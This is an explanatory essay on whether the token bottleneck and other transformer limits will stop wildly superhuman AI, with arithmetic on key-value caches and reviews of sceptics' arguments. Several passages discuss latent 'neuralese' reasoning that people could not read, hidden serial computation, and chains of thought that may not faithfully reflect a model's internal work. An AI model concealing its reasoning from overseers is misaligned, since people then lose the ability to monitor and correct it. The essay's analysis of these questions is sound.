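# Will the token bottleneck and other limits of transformer language models block wildly superhuman AI?

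## How language models compute, and what is being asked of them

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Nearly all the leading models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. They read and write in tokens, each a word or part of one, and normally produce one token at a time, choosing each based on all the tokens before it. Any work a model does on a hard problem must happen either within the computation that produces a single token or in the text it writes before reaching its answer.

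People disagree about whether this arrangement limits how far AI can go. One token carries about 17 bits of information, while the internal state behind it holds thousands of numbers. Some forecasters expect this bottleneck, together with other features of the transformer, to stop progress before AI gets far beyond the best humans. Others answer that human thought passes through narrow channels too, or that engineers will remove the limits once they start to slow progress. Judging between these views requires knowing fairly exactly what a transformer can and cannot carry forward from one token to the next, which popular accounts often get wrong.

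### One token on its way through the network

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Fred takes the day off work, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Suppose a model has just reached the word "bank".

That word is one entry in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. The model looks up the token's embedding, a row of numbers set during training. At this point the numbers are the same whether the story is about rivers or money. They become the starting value of the residual stream at that word's position. Each token position has its own residual stream, a list of thousands of numbers that every layer reads and updates.

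Each layer then does two things. Its attention step gathers information from other positions. From the residual stream at "bank" the layer computes a vector called a query, and every position up to and including "bank" has a key and a value, also vectors. The layer compares the query *q* with each key *k* and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight on position *j* = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*)

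Here *d* is the length of the query. The layer sums the values in those proportions, so a large weight on "fishing pole" brings in something about angling. A real layer runs many such comparisons side by side. Its second step, the feed-forward block, works on one position alone: it multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by another matrix. Both steps add their result to the stream and leave the old contents in the sum. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer amounts to:

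*x* ← *x* + attention(*x*, earlier positions)
*x* ← *x* + feed-forward(*x*)

The next layer then does the same with its own matrices. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, has 94 layers. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counts five sequential operations in each layer, three in attention and two in the feed-forward block, for a total of 470. Developers of the leading commercial models mostly don't disclose their layer counts, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* guesses around 100.

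After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. The computation from embedding to probabilities is called a forward pass. Ordinary software outside the network then draws one token according to the probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. The next forward pass starts from that token's embedding.

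Sampling discards much of the information in the model's final vector. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), which proposes a modified transformer, describes that vector as a richer record than the token drawn from it. If the model gives one word a probability of 50% and another 45%, and the first is sampled, the bottom layer of the next pass receives that word and no information about the second.

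### What carries over to the next token

While the model was processing "bank", every layer computed a key and a value for that position. The model keeps these in the key-value cache and reads from it through attention at every later position, so it does not start afresh from the text each time. Lunt, a working programmer, writes in the sceptical forecast *My AI Predictions for 2027* that the intermediate states are completely wiped after each token, which is mistaken if taken literally.

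Running the same tokens through the same network would recreate the cache, so in that sense it adds no new information. But the cache lets later passes build on earlier work without repeating it, and after a long text it holds an enormous number of results that the model can use.

The main restriction is that a layer at a new position can draw only on what lower layers computed at earlier positions, as *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains. In a model with 94 layers, if a result first appears at layer 60, only layers 61 to 94 can use it at later positions, which leaves at most 34 layers of further work. The output of layer 94 never enters the cache because there is no layer above it to use it.

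If we picture the computation as a grid, with positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top, internal results move right and up but never down. This creates the token bottleneck, where results from the last layers can re-enter the first layers only as the token chosen and added to the text.

Fred's bank shows how this might matter. Earlier research on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, found that at an ambiguous word the shallow layers represented a mixture of both meanings, while the deep layers represented only one. In Mozer and colleagues' illustration, the meaning "river bank" is fixed at the sixth layer, so the first five layers at every later word cannot use it. They link this to a conversation in which Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice on footwear for a river bank and then rated it highly likely that the same bank had a cash machine.

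The mistake is less closely linked to the upward-only flow of information than it appears. The model's first answer contained the words "river bank", so the right reading was already in the text, available to the bottom layer, when the second question came. Mozer and colleagues also report that newer models make this mistake much less often. Information flows only upward in every standard transformer, but one anecdote does not settle how much trouble this causes.

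Developers build networks this way because it makes training on vast amounts of text affordable. No layer depends on the output of a higher layer at an earlier position, so a computer can process all the positions of a training text at once. Wang and colleagues observe that the restriction has no benefit when the model is writing, since it then produces tokens one after another anyway.

The obvious alternative is recurrence, which means feeding a network's internal state back into its own earlier layers. It has two easily confused forms. A network can pass its top-layer state for one token to the bottom layer for the next, so that information can return to the lower layers without going through the text. Or it can run the same token through the same layers several times before choosing an output, as in a looped transformer. This adds computation to each token but doesn't increase how much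 information can pass between tokens. According to press reports in September 2026, OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, uses looping. The machine-learning writer Raschka thinks the reports are probably right but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed them.

### Working on paper

When a problem takes more sequential steps than a transformer has layers, the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back. The working it writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. Raschka gives the example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, goes back, tries 3 and 7, and checks both conditions again. Each token of the working takes a full forward pass to generate, and the next pass can start from that token at the bottom layer. A 94-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens has run 94,000 layers in sequence,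 although each return from the top layer to the bottom went through a single token.

Models learn to write out their reasoning partly from human text, which contains many examples of people doing the same. Reasoning models get further training in it, mostly through a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer gives the model a task whose answer software can check, such as an arithmetic problem or a program that must pass tests. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, usually many times. The software checks the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the token choices in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply the reasoning or grade its individual steps.

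The reward goes to the whole attempt because sampling interrupts the usual way of training a neural network. Ordinary training traces an error backwards through the computation to work out how each number should have differed. Drawing one token from a list is not a smooth operation, so the error can't be traced back through it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to measure how much computation a model can do out of sight, points out that current training therefore never carries a correction from the input of one pass back into the output of the pass before. The reward teaches the model which written steps tend to end well, but not how to shape its internal state to help the next pass.

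Latent reasoning, which forecasters also call neuralese, would replace or supplement the written steps with vectors passed from one step to the next. A model that reasoned this way could pass on far more information at each step, but people could no longer follow its reasoning just by reading it. Raschka cautions that even the reasoning models write out today may not faithfully describe what happens inside the network.

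### Four limits

People who say that "the architecture" will hold AI back may mean any of several limits, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

Bandwidth is the amount of information that can pass from the top of the network to the bottom between one token and the next. Strictly speaking, the token bottleneck is the limit on this bandwidth. The cache eases the limit by carrying a lot of information from earlier tokens to later ones, but that information moves only sideways and upwards through the layers. A conclusion that forms late in the network must therefore be reduced to a single token before the early layers can work on it.

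Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another, and adding processors does not reduce it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, stress that a transformer does a huge amount of work in parallel but only a limited amount in series, except when it writes. Lunt's example is the Collatz procedure, which repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1, and each step needs the result of the last. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, so getting the answer in one forward pass looks hopeless unless the model has memorised it or found a shortcut. If the model can write the steps down, the number of layers is no longer the obstacle.

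A design can increase bandwidth or depth without increasing the other. Wang and colleagues feed the top-layer state back into the bottom layer, which carries more information from one token to the next. They note that this does not raise the order of serial depth while the model writes, since *T* tokens passing through *L* layers still form a chain whose length grows as *T* × *L*. A looped transformer adds depth per token but still feeds back only a single token between steps.

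A model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed once it is in use, and its cache is only for the current text. When a conversation ends, what the model worked out survives only if someone, or the model itself, has saved it as notes for the model to read later. A human researcher, by contrast, changes over a year of work on a project in ways that no notebook captures. Models lack this ability to make lasting changes in what they know or can do while in use, which is called continual learning. A wider channel or a deeper pass would not supply it. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a permanent memory made of vectors could hold the product of any amount of earlier hidden computation, so giving models lasting memory might also lift the depth limit.

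Errors can also build up, because each token the software draws becomes part of the input for everything after it. If a task took 1,000 steps, each step had a 99.9% chance of being right, and no later step could repair an earlier one, the model would finish without a mistake about 37% of the time. This result depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes can't be repaired. The model that tried 5 and 5 did recover, and training on checkable tasks rewards such recovery. The usual overall measure of how far a model gets before things go wrong is its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. All four limits affect the time horizon, as do many other factors, so a short horizon doesn't show which limit is responsible.

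### Three claims about a very high bar

Wildly superhuman AI would be far better than the best human experts at most intellectual work. A system that matched or slightly surpassed those experts would not qualify, nor would one that was unbeatable only at chess or a few mathematical benchmarks. A limit could therefore rule out wildly superhuman AI and still allow AI that does most office work.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, a group of forecasters estimated how long people working without AI help would need to develop superintelligence. According to Lunt, they thought it would take three to four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and another 19 years to get from there to a superintelligent one. They expected AI to do the research itself and shorten both gaps to months. Lunt regards all these numbers as guesswork, and they do rest heavily on judgement.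 Still, even the people best known for expecting rapid progress put the longer gap above the level of the best humans.

One can claim that the limits of transformers will permanently block wildly superhuman AI, that they will delay it, or that they will force a change of architecture first. Writers in this debate often switch between these claims.

Lunt comes closest to the first claim, but his considered position is the third. He expects language models to plateau and writes that superintelligence "won't happen at all until we switch architectures," which makes the limits final for only one kind of network. He adds that AI will eventually be a major problem anyway. Mozer and colleagues also want a change, to recurrent networks, but on the narrower grounds that written reasoning is a wasteful way to keep track of a changing situation. They make no forecast about superintelligence.

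The evidence in Wang and colleagues' paper better fits the claim that the bottleneck will delay wildly superhuman AI rather than block it. They say the bottleneck creates extra work, because a model must either use tokens to describe its internal state or compute that state again. In their tests, a small model with the wider channel matched or approached standard models trained on roughly one and a half times as much text. Developers can make up for a disadvantage of that size with more computing if it stays the same in models hundreds of times larger, but nobody has shown that it does.

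*AI 2027* treats the token bottleneck as severe but predicted that developers would get around it with neuralese in March 2027, so the bottleneck delays very little in its scenario. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives six reasons to expect such a move and seven to doubt it, and reaches no firm view. Others compare the models' limits with those of human thought and dispute a more basic assumption, that we can learn much about how capable a thinker can become from how narrow its channel is.

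Much of the disagreement over the third claim is about what counts as a new architecture. Wang and colleagues changed two lines of the loop that generates text and kept the ordinary training method for about the first three-quarters of the run. Lunt has in mind a network with a persistent internal state, which would be expensive to train and might need new hardware, and he doubts it should still be called a language model. If the smaller change is enough, switching architectures may take developers little more than one training cycle.

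## The case that the architecture will block progress

People who expect transformers to stall often start from the mistakes they have watched models make. To get from the design of the network to a limit on progress, they need four premises:

1. Between one token and the next, a model loses most of what its last layers have worked out.
2. Doing far better than the best experts on hard problems requires what the model loses.
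3. Writing more tokens cannot make up for the loss.
4. No cheap change to the architecture can make up for it either.

If all four premises are true, bigger transformers will level off before they become wildly superhuman, and replacing them will take years of research. Lunt's forecast includes a version of each premise, though he doesn't lay them out this way. Arithmetic is enough to check the first.

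### How much a model loses at each token

*AI 2027* puts a number on the loss. Picking one of *N* equally likely options conveys log₂ *N* bits, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 a token conveys at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

A residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a common size, has room for far more if each number takes 16 bits:

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

A model would have to write about 3,950 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, to copy out one such state in full.

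Both figures are upper limits. A token that the model was already 50% likely to pick conveys only one bit, so a token often carries less information than the calculated figure. The residual stream probably also holds much less than its capacity, since networks usually keep working when engineers round their numbers to fewer bits. The model could recompute the state it loses at each token from the text, but it would have to repeat work it had already done.

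Some of that work may not be worth keeping. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* considers the possibility that tokens already capture the distinctions that matter in the model's states. Starting afresh at each token might even help by leaving the early layers free to specialise in grammar and basic features. The essay leans against this view, because it would be strange if symbols for human speech sounds were the best language for a machine that can use rich vectors. It's reasonable to suspect that a better medium exists, but this argument doesn't show how much better it would be.

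### What the key-value cache carries

The calculation covers only one of the two routes from one token to the next. The other is the key-value cache, and its size is easy to work out for an open model. According to the configuration that Alibaba publishes with Qwen3-235B, each of the model's 94 layers stores four keys and four values for every token, and each of these is a list of 128 numbers:

94 × (4 + 4) × 128 = 96,256 numbers

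At 16 bits each, that makes about 1.54 million bits per token, more than 90,000 times what the token itself can convey. After 10,000 tokens the cache takes up nearly two gigabytes. This model's residual stream happens to have 4,096 numbers, so the two routes can go side by side with the one that is missing:

| What could pass to the next position | Capacity in bits | Where the next pass can use it |
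|---|---|---|
| The chosen token | about 17 | Every layer |
| The key-value cache entry | about 1,540,000 | Only layers above the one that produced each result |
| The last layer's vector | 65,536 | Nowhere, in a standard transformer |

So the first premise is true only of the route back to the early layers. The first layer is the most restricted. Its keys and values come straight from the embeddings, so it has access to earlier tokens but not to anything the network computed about them. Higher layers have access to more of that computation.

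These figures are again capacities, and a model may not use a large cache well. But the claim that a model passes on 17 bits and forgets the rest leaves out the cache, a channel tens of thousands of times as wide. The premise should be narrowed to the claim that a model can't start a new pass from its most finished conclusions unless it has written them down. How much this hurts a model depends on how often hard problems require such a start, which the second premise addresses.

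### Lunt's deep and shallow thinking

Lunt argued in 2025 that there are two kinds of human thinking and that language models are good at only one. Shallow thinking covers recall and any step-by-step handling of information, including arithmetic of any length. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes a new and useful connection, as when a comedian finds a joke or a scientist has an idea. Lunt doubts that anyone could do this by following steps, because there would be too many combinations to try. He supposes that the unconscious mind searches many paths in parallel. He thinks models have improved enormously at shallow thinking and hardly at all at deep thinking. He bases this on his own programming work with them and says he is guessing.

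Lunt blames the architecture, and his first complaint is that the networks are too wide. GPT-3 has 96 layers, but it is 49,152 units across at its widest. A network like that can store a vast number of patterns separately, so training puts little pressure on it to find the general rule behind them. It might learn that correlation isn't causation once for psychology papers and again for software experiments, without connecting the two. Lunt calls the result "10,000 morons stapled together". People can't memorise the internet, so they have to condense their experience into general rules.

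Lunt offers no measurement of this, and one commenter replied that the brain is much wider than GPT-3 and possibly shallower. A conscious reaction takes about 200 milliseconds, and a neuron needs about one millisecond to influence its neighbours, so the reaction can involve a chain of at most 200 neurons. Lunt answered that nobody does deep thinking in a fifth of a second, and that the brain's loops allow far longer chains over a longer stretch. He's right, but a model that writes for several minutes also runs a chain far longer than its layer count, so comparing a single pass with a single reaction is weak evidence for either side.

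Lunt's second complaint is that the networks are too linear. Searching for an idea requires abandoning bad paths and going back, but a forward pass can't return to an earlier layer to try something else. He compares the model to a person who thinks about a hard problem for ten seconds, writes down one word and then forgets everything else about the problem, including which paths looked promising and any half-formed concepts. The person starts the next ten seconds with only the words on the page. Lunt regards chain of thought as a hack that makes it easier to change course but doesn't restore what the person forgot. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, replied that someone with years of practice would learn to work this way, though inefficiently.

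Other commenters said the comparison misdescribed how the model works, because the cache keeps the internal results for every earlier token. Lunt first called the cache just an optimisation, then said that it never stores the much wider vector that each feed-forward block briefly produces before squeezing it down again. He imagined a far-future model that works out a cure for cancer inside one such block, passes on little of it because the next word doesn't require it, and has to work it out again one token later. Radford Neal, a statistician known for his work on neural networks, pointed out that the block's inputs remain available and that the block is only a layer or two deep, so repeating its work takes little computation. Lunt agreed that the model would be repeating computation, not losing information, and said that this might be a small issue or a big one.

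Part of his complaint is still valid. Suppose layer 30 computes that a passage is about politics. At the next token, layer 30 has to compute this again, because only layers 31 and above can use the earlier result. If the next token's result builds on the earlier one, it forms at layer 31, and the one after that forms at layer 32. When every token's result depends on the previous one, the chain moves up one layer per token until there are no layers left. This difficulty with tracking a changing situation led Mozer and colleagues to call for recurrence.

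In the corrected comparison, the person remembers every earlier ten-second stretch, but at the fifth second of the present one can recall only what had come to mind by the fourth second of the others. A thought that arrives in the tenth second survives only in the word written on the page. This would be an odd and annoying way to think, but it is much less clear that it would rule out original ideas than it was when the person forgot everything.

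### From lost memory to the cost of search

Lunt's follow-up essay, *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, makes a stronger case for the second premise and relies much less on the bottleneck. It describes hard problems as searches through a space that grows exponentially. Chess has at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, and still about 10⁴⁰ without the obvious blunders. People manage because they have learned patterns that let them ignore nearly all of the remaining games. In this version, deep thinking means discovering such patterns, and shallow thinking means using them.

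His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go better than any human in three days by playing millions of games against itself. Playing one game with the finished program takes 10 to 100 billion times less computing than training it did. The discoveries all happened during training, and the finished network only applies them. A language model in use is in the same position, Lunt argues, because its weights stay fixed. An AI that could make discoveries while it works would need to keep learning, and running it would cost something closer to what training costs now. His very rough guess is that GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model of early 2025, fell short of the necessary computing power by a factor of at least a million. If the power available to AI grows 2.25 times a year, closing that gap takes about 17 years:

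ln 1,000,000 / ln 2.25 ≈ 17

The comparison with AlphaGo Zero probably overstates how much compute discovery takes. That program had to work out all of Go strategy from scratch. Researchers usually learn a field before they have a new idea in it, and Lunt himself says that knowing existing insights is one of the two things that set great researchers apart. A language model starts with more of those insights than any person, so a single discovery should take much less compute than a full training run, though this argument isn't enough to estimate how much less.

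The theory is also difficult to test. When a model solves a hard problem, Lunt can always suspect that someone had already had the crucial insight and the model had memorised it. To avoid this, he proposed testing models on randomly generated games where human knowledge wouldn't help. At first he was so sure the models would fail that he saw no point in running the experiment. He later tried something similar, and noticed that shallow thinking is an advantage in unfamiliar board games too, which makes the results harder to interpret.

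### Whether more tokens or a new design would help

Lunt's concessions reduce the third premise to a claim about price. He accepts that a language model could in theory learn chess from scratch by writing out game after game and noting what it learned from each. In the discussion of his first essay, he went further and said that an enormous ChatGPT with gigabytes of text to work in would eventually be a recipe for superintelligent AI. But he thinks the scale required is far too expensive.

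How much the token bottleneck slows a model depends on how much of its late-layer state must get back to the early layers. If the model needs all 65,536 bits, it must write thousands of tokens each time, which makes long chains of reasoning impractical. If the useful part is a 200-bit conclusion, 12 tokens would be enough in theory, and perhaps 50 in ordinary English, which is wordy and predictable. Current models routinely write that much. Neither Lunt nor *AI 2027* measures the useful part. *AI 2027* guessed that companies had not yet adopted neuralese because its benefit was small compared with the damage to training efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models lose something indispensable at every token.

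Arguments of this type also have a poor track record. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a reply to the 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, describes a pattern that goes back to the early days of neural networks. Researchers set a simple puzzle, make it larger until the network fails, and conclude that networks have a fundamental limitation. One standard answer has been that modern networks have many layers and can represent more complicated functions than the ones in the proof. A commenter on Lunt's first essay made the related point that such proofs tend to show only that a model can't do a task in one particular way. The Collatz procedure is an example, since a model can't do it in a single pass but can if it writes out the steps. The next such argument could still be right, but this history is a reason to ask for more than a plausible mechanism.

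The fourth premise has better support. Recurrent networks are hard to train in parallel, and *13 Arguments* adds two further problems. First, corrections passed back through many repeated steps tend to become unstable. Researchers have known this for about 30 years, and somebody would probably have found an easy fix if there were one. Second, deeper computation takes longer per token, and companies seldom let a training run last more than six months, so a deeper network can train on less text. When the essay appeared, no model that reasoned in hidden vectors had worked at large scale. Small modifications had failed, which the essay took as a sign that success would require a drastically different design.

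Lunt adds that even neuralese would lose information unless the vectors passed on were about as large as the model's entire internal state. Lunt again overlooks the cache. The upper layers can already read most of the earlier state, so a vector sent back to the bottom has to carry only what the lower layers are missing. Wang and colleagues' small modification, which does this, is also newer than both essays. It worked in a small model, so the premise now depends on whether such changes still work in models as large as the leading ones.

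### Sceptics who blame the training

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, claimed that training a model to predict the next token makes deliberation across tokens essentially impossible, since each prediction gets a fixed amount of computation. A commenter called hmys undercut part of this argument by replying that training does reward planning ahead. When a prediction 100 tokens later goes wrong, the correction flows back through attention and adjusts how the model represents the earlier token. Training therefore favours computation at one token that helps predict much later ones, even though the stated task is always to predict the next token.

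Wyeth accepted this and said that it invalidated an important part of his view. He now thought that a transformer could consider a text in greater and greater depth as the text grew. A second commenter, williawa, objected that a chain of unwritten computation still runs out of layers, however long the text is. Wyeth concluded that models retain most of their earlier computation but get no extra sequential steps to build on it unless they write. The cache calculation also supports this conclusion.

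Wyeth kept a separate objection. To reason well at length, a model must choose words because they will help it solve the problem, and he suspected that nobody knew how to train such goal-directed thinking. He wrote this in February 2025, when reasoning models were a few months old. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards addresses this objection directly.

Wyeth also said that a true and reasonably novel paper in mathematics or theoretical physics, with a language model as the main contributor, would change his mind completely. By July 2026, the newsletter essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* could cite the unit distance problem, an open question in geometry on which an AI succeeded by applying an idea from a different subfield. That looks close to what Wyeth asked for, and like the kind of connection between distant ideas that Lunt said models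 hardly ever make.

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025), another well-known sceptic, hardly relies on the token bottleneck. He expects models to keep improving on measured tasks without becoming generally smarter. He thinks they do well on problems that resemble their training data, or where a human reader makes the output useful, but lose track of their reasoning when a task requires a long series of inferences. He concludes that no known route of improvement leads to artificial general intelligence, though he described himself as not fully committed to the view. He based these predictions on the behaviour of early 2025 models. Even if they are right, they lend little support to the claim that the token bottleneck is what holds models back, because a wider channel between tokens would not obviously fix any of the faults he lists.

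### The ceiling from imitating people

The most common argument for a limit near human level is that models learn from text people wrote, and a perfect imitator of people would be only as capable as people. This argument doesn't depend on the architecture. A more careful version is that models may go somewhat beyond human level, but we shouldn't extrapolate from the early trend. Each new GPT model came closer to good human writing, and beyond human level there is no human writing to approach.

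Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, answered in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that these models are trained to predict text, which can be much harder than writing it. He gives the example of a web page that lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Anyone can write such a list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. But a model that has just read the product must factor it to predict what comes next, which no known method can do in practice when the primes are large enough. Similarly, scientists can write the results section of a paper by reporting what happened in their experiment, while a model predicting that section has to know how the experiment would turn out.

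*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors* gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of a disease that nobody understands, including one about a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. A weak model predicts the fever because coughs and fevers often appear together. To predict better, a model has to learn something about how the disease works, and it could learn more about it than the doctors knew.

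This defeats the simple version of the argument, because the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. But it doesn't show that any real model will improve that far. No amount of reward will teach a transformer to factor huge numbers in a single pass, and commenters objected that Yudkowsky had confused how hard the task is with how well a trained system would do it. He gives a reason for doubt himself, noting that GPT-4 has perhaps 200 serial steps to predict words that a person may have spent hours choosing. This connects the two arguments for a ceiling, because the text may contain lessons beyond human ability that a model can't learn in so few steps.

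A model may also have an ability without using it. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who can foresee all your mistakes. She is less error-prone than you are, but she makes your mistakes when she plays you. Similarly, a model that understood the new disease better than the doctors would still write what they would have written if it only continued their notes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a predictor could become much smarter than a human in the limit. He added that the training objective alone doesn't determine how a model does its most useful thinking.

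Reinforcement learning closes much of this gap because it rewards correct answers, whether or not a person would have given them. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games to imitate and surpassed every human player. Language models used to get little training of this kind. *13 Arguments* reports that until recently companies used about 100 times as much computing for the initial text prediction as for all later training, and that xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 implied roughly equal amounts for the two. A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay called it academic to ask what a pure text predictor could do, since developers had stopped building them.

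Reinforcement learning needs a quick way to find out whether an answer was right. Software can check a proof or run a program in seconds, and it can play out a game of Go almost as fast. Lunt points out that the human body and the economy have no simulator like this, and that their rules are only partly known. An AI that had to build a particle collider to test its ideas would not learn physics as fast as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, whether it was a transformer or a recurrent network.

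## The reply that human thought is limited too

Some of Lunt's critics reply that a bottleneck does not by itself limit what a thinker can do, and they cite humans as evidence. People speak one word at a time, keep only a handful of items in mind and need pen and paper for long division, yet they worked out general relativity and the structure of DNA.

The reply challenges the premise that a model could far outperform the best experts only if it kept what it loses at each token. It works only if the limits on human thought resemble the token bottleneck, and they only partly do. It also requires extrapolating from human-level performance to systems far above that level.

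### How narrow the human channel is

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in or give out useful information at about 10 bits a second, whatever they are doing. Their main example is a typist copying English at 120 words a minute. A reader can guess most of the letters in an English sentence from what came before, so each letter conveys only about one bit:

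2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

An interview with the pair in The Transmitter puts the same figure another way. In the next second the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10. The measure leaves out a lot by design. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder does not.

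Typing speed might only reflect how slowly fingers move, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it without looking. In one record attempt, studying the cube took about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. Memory contests give similar results. One champion studied pages of binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them. Another memorised the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds and could still recall it after a five-minute wait.

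Zheng and Meister's table gives higher rates for some activities, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. It also lists 39 for speech in 17 languages, from a 2019 study by Coupé and colleagues, although Zheng and Meister's own estimate for listening to English is 13. Much of that gap probably comes from how Coupé's team measured information. They calculated how much each syllable adds when you know only the syllable before it. Someone following the whole sentence could guess more, and so would learn less from each syllable.

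Not everyone accepts 10 bits a second as a figure for the whole person. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, Case Western Reserve University, 2025). *The restless brain*, an article on the brain's spontaneous activity, gives 100 bits a second or less for conscious awareness. Both figures are tiny beside the billion bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for the senses, so the difference between them hardly matters for this argument.

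Working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is consciously working on, is a closer parallel to the token bottleneck than typing speed is. *Artificial Stupidity*, which surveys human cognitive limits, cites George Miller's classic estimate of about seven items, give or take two. The psychologist Nelson Cowan later argued for about four, once experimenters stop people from rehearsing the items or grouping them. If each item were one of 100,000 familiar concepts, four would amount to

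4 × 16.6 ≈ 66 bits

or as much as four tokens can convey at most.

But an item in working memory, or a token, can give access to far more information than the bits in its label. A mathematician who thinks of "compactness" uses one place in working memory and gains access to everything she knows about compactness. Similarly, when a model writes "Lemma 3", attention can fetch results that the model stored in its key-value cache while writing out the lemma.

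### The same measure applied to a model

At the same one bit per character used for the typist, a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 380 bits a second. A token averages about three-quarters of a word, or nearly four characters, so it conveys perhaps 3.8 bits. The true figure could well be lower, because written reasoning often repeats itself. The ceiling of 16.6 bits per token would give 1,660 bits a second, but that isn't comparable with the typist's rate, which would also be several times higher if every key were equally likely.

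The mouse figures in the table come from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, which tested people on standard pointing tasks. The other human figures are Zheng and Meister's.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pointing with a mouse | 4.8 to 6.4 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
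| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Model writing 100 tokens a second, at 3.8 bits per token | 380 |
| The same model at the 16.6-bit ceiling | 1,660 |

On this measure, the model's channel is nearly 40 times as wide as the typist's and about ten times as wide as speech, using the highest estimate for speech. People do scientific work through these narrower channels, so anyone who thinks a few bits per token rule out such work has to explain how people manage it.

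One explanation, though, is that very little of a person's thinking has to go out through this channel. According to Lunt, stand-up comedians write for hours every day to produce one hour of clever jokes a year. At a comfortable speaking rate of 160 words a minute, that hour is 9,600 words, or about 48,000 bits at one bit per character, and a fast typist could enter it in 80 minutes. Comedians spend the rest of their writing time finding the jokes, and a faster output channel would not speed that up. Similarly, a scientific paper of 8,000 words contains about 40,000 bits, less than a single residual stream of 4,096 numbers can hold.

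The figure of 10 bits a second measures how fast people exchange information with the world, whereas the token bottleneck restricts how a model feeds its conclusions back to the start of its computation. A person can keep thinking for an hour without saying anything, but a standard transformer gets only one forward pass if it writes nothing.

### What the brain keeps between words

A person's brain activity doesn't stop or restart when they finish a word. *The restless brain* describes how little of that activity comes from outside the brain. By its figures, about 10 billion bits a second reach the retina, but only about 10,000 reach the layer of visual cortex that receives visual input. In that layer and the relay station before it, fewer than 10% of the synapses carry incoming visual information, and most carry signals from elsewhere in the brain.

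The brain also transmits far more information internally than a person outputs. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person does, and the brain has billions of them. This makes it hard to argue that all human thought passes through a channel of 10 bits a second.

A transformer also has a wide hidden channel. At 100 tokens a second, the key-value cache of Qwen3-235B grows by about 154 million bits a second. Unlike a transformer, the brain can send a finished conclusion back through the same circuits without putting it into words.

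Zheng and Meister do consider the objection that most thinking is unconscious, but they answer it only for learning from the senses. Their example is an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines at a 40-degree range of angles instead of the full 180, and their brains adapted. Even if a kitten learned the new range perfectly, it acquired only about two bits:

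log₂ (180 / 40) ≈ 2.2

This is a good reason to doubt that people take in a great deal of detail without noticing. But it has no bearing on how much work the brain does on information it already has, which would include Lunt's parallel unconscious search. Meister told Scientific American that people's inability to have 1,000 thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery", but he presumably means conscious thoughts. If Lunt is right that unconscious thoughts do run in parallel, the measured limits on human behaviour leave out the part of thinking that he says models lack. Nobody has measured that part in bits, so the human figures can't show that he is wrong.

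### Thinking through a text display

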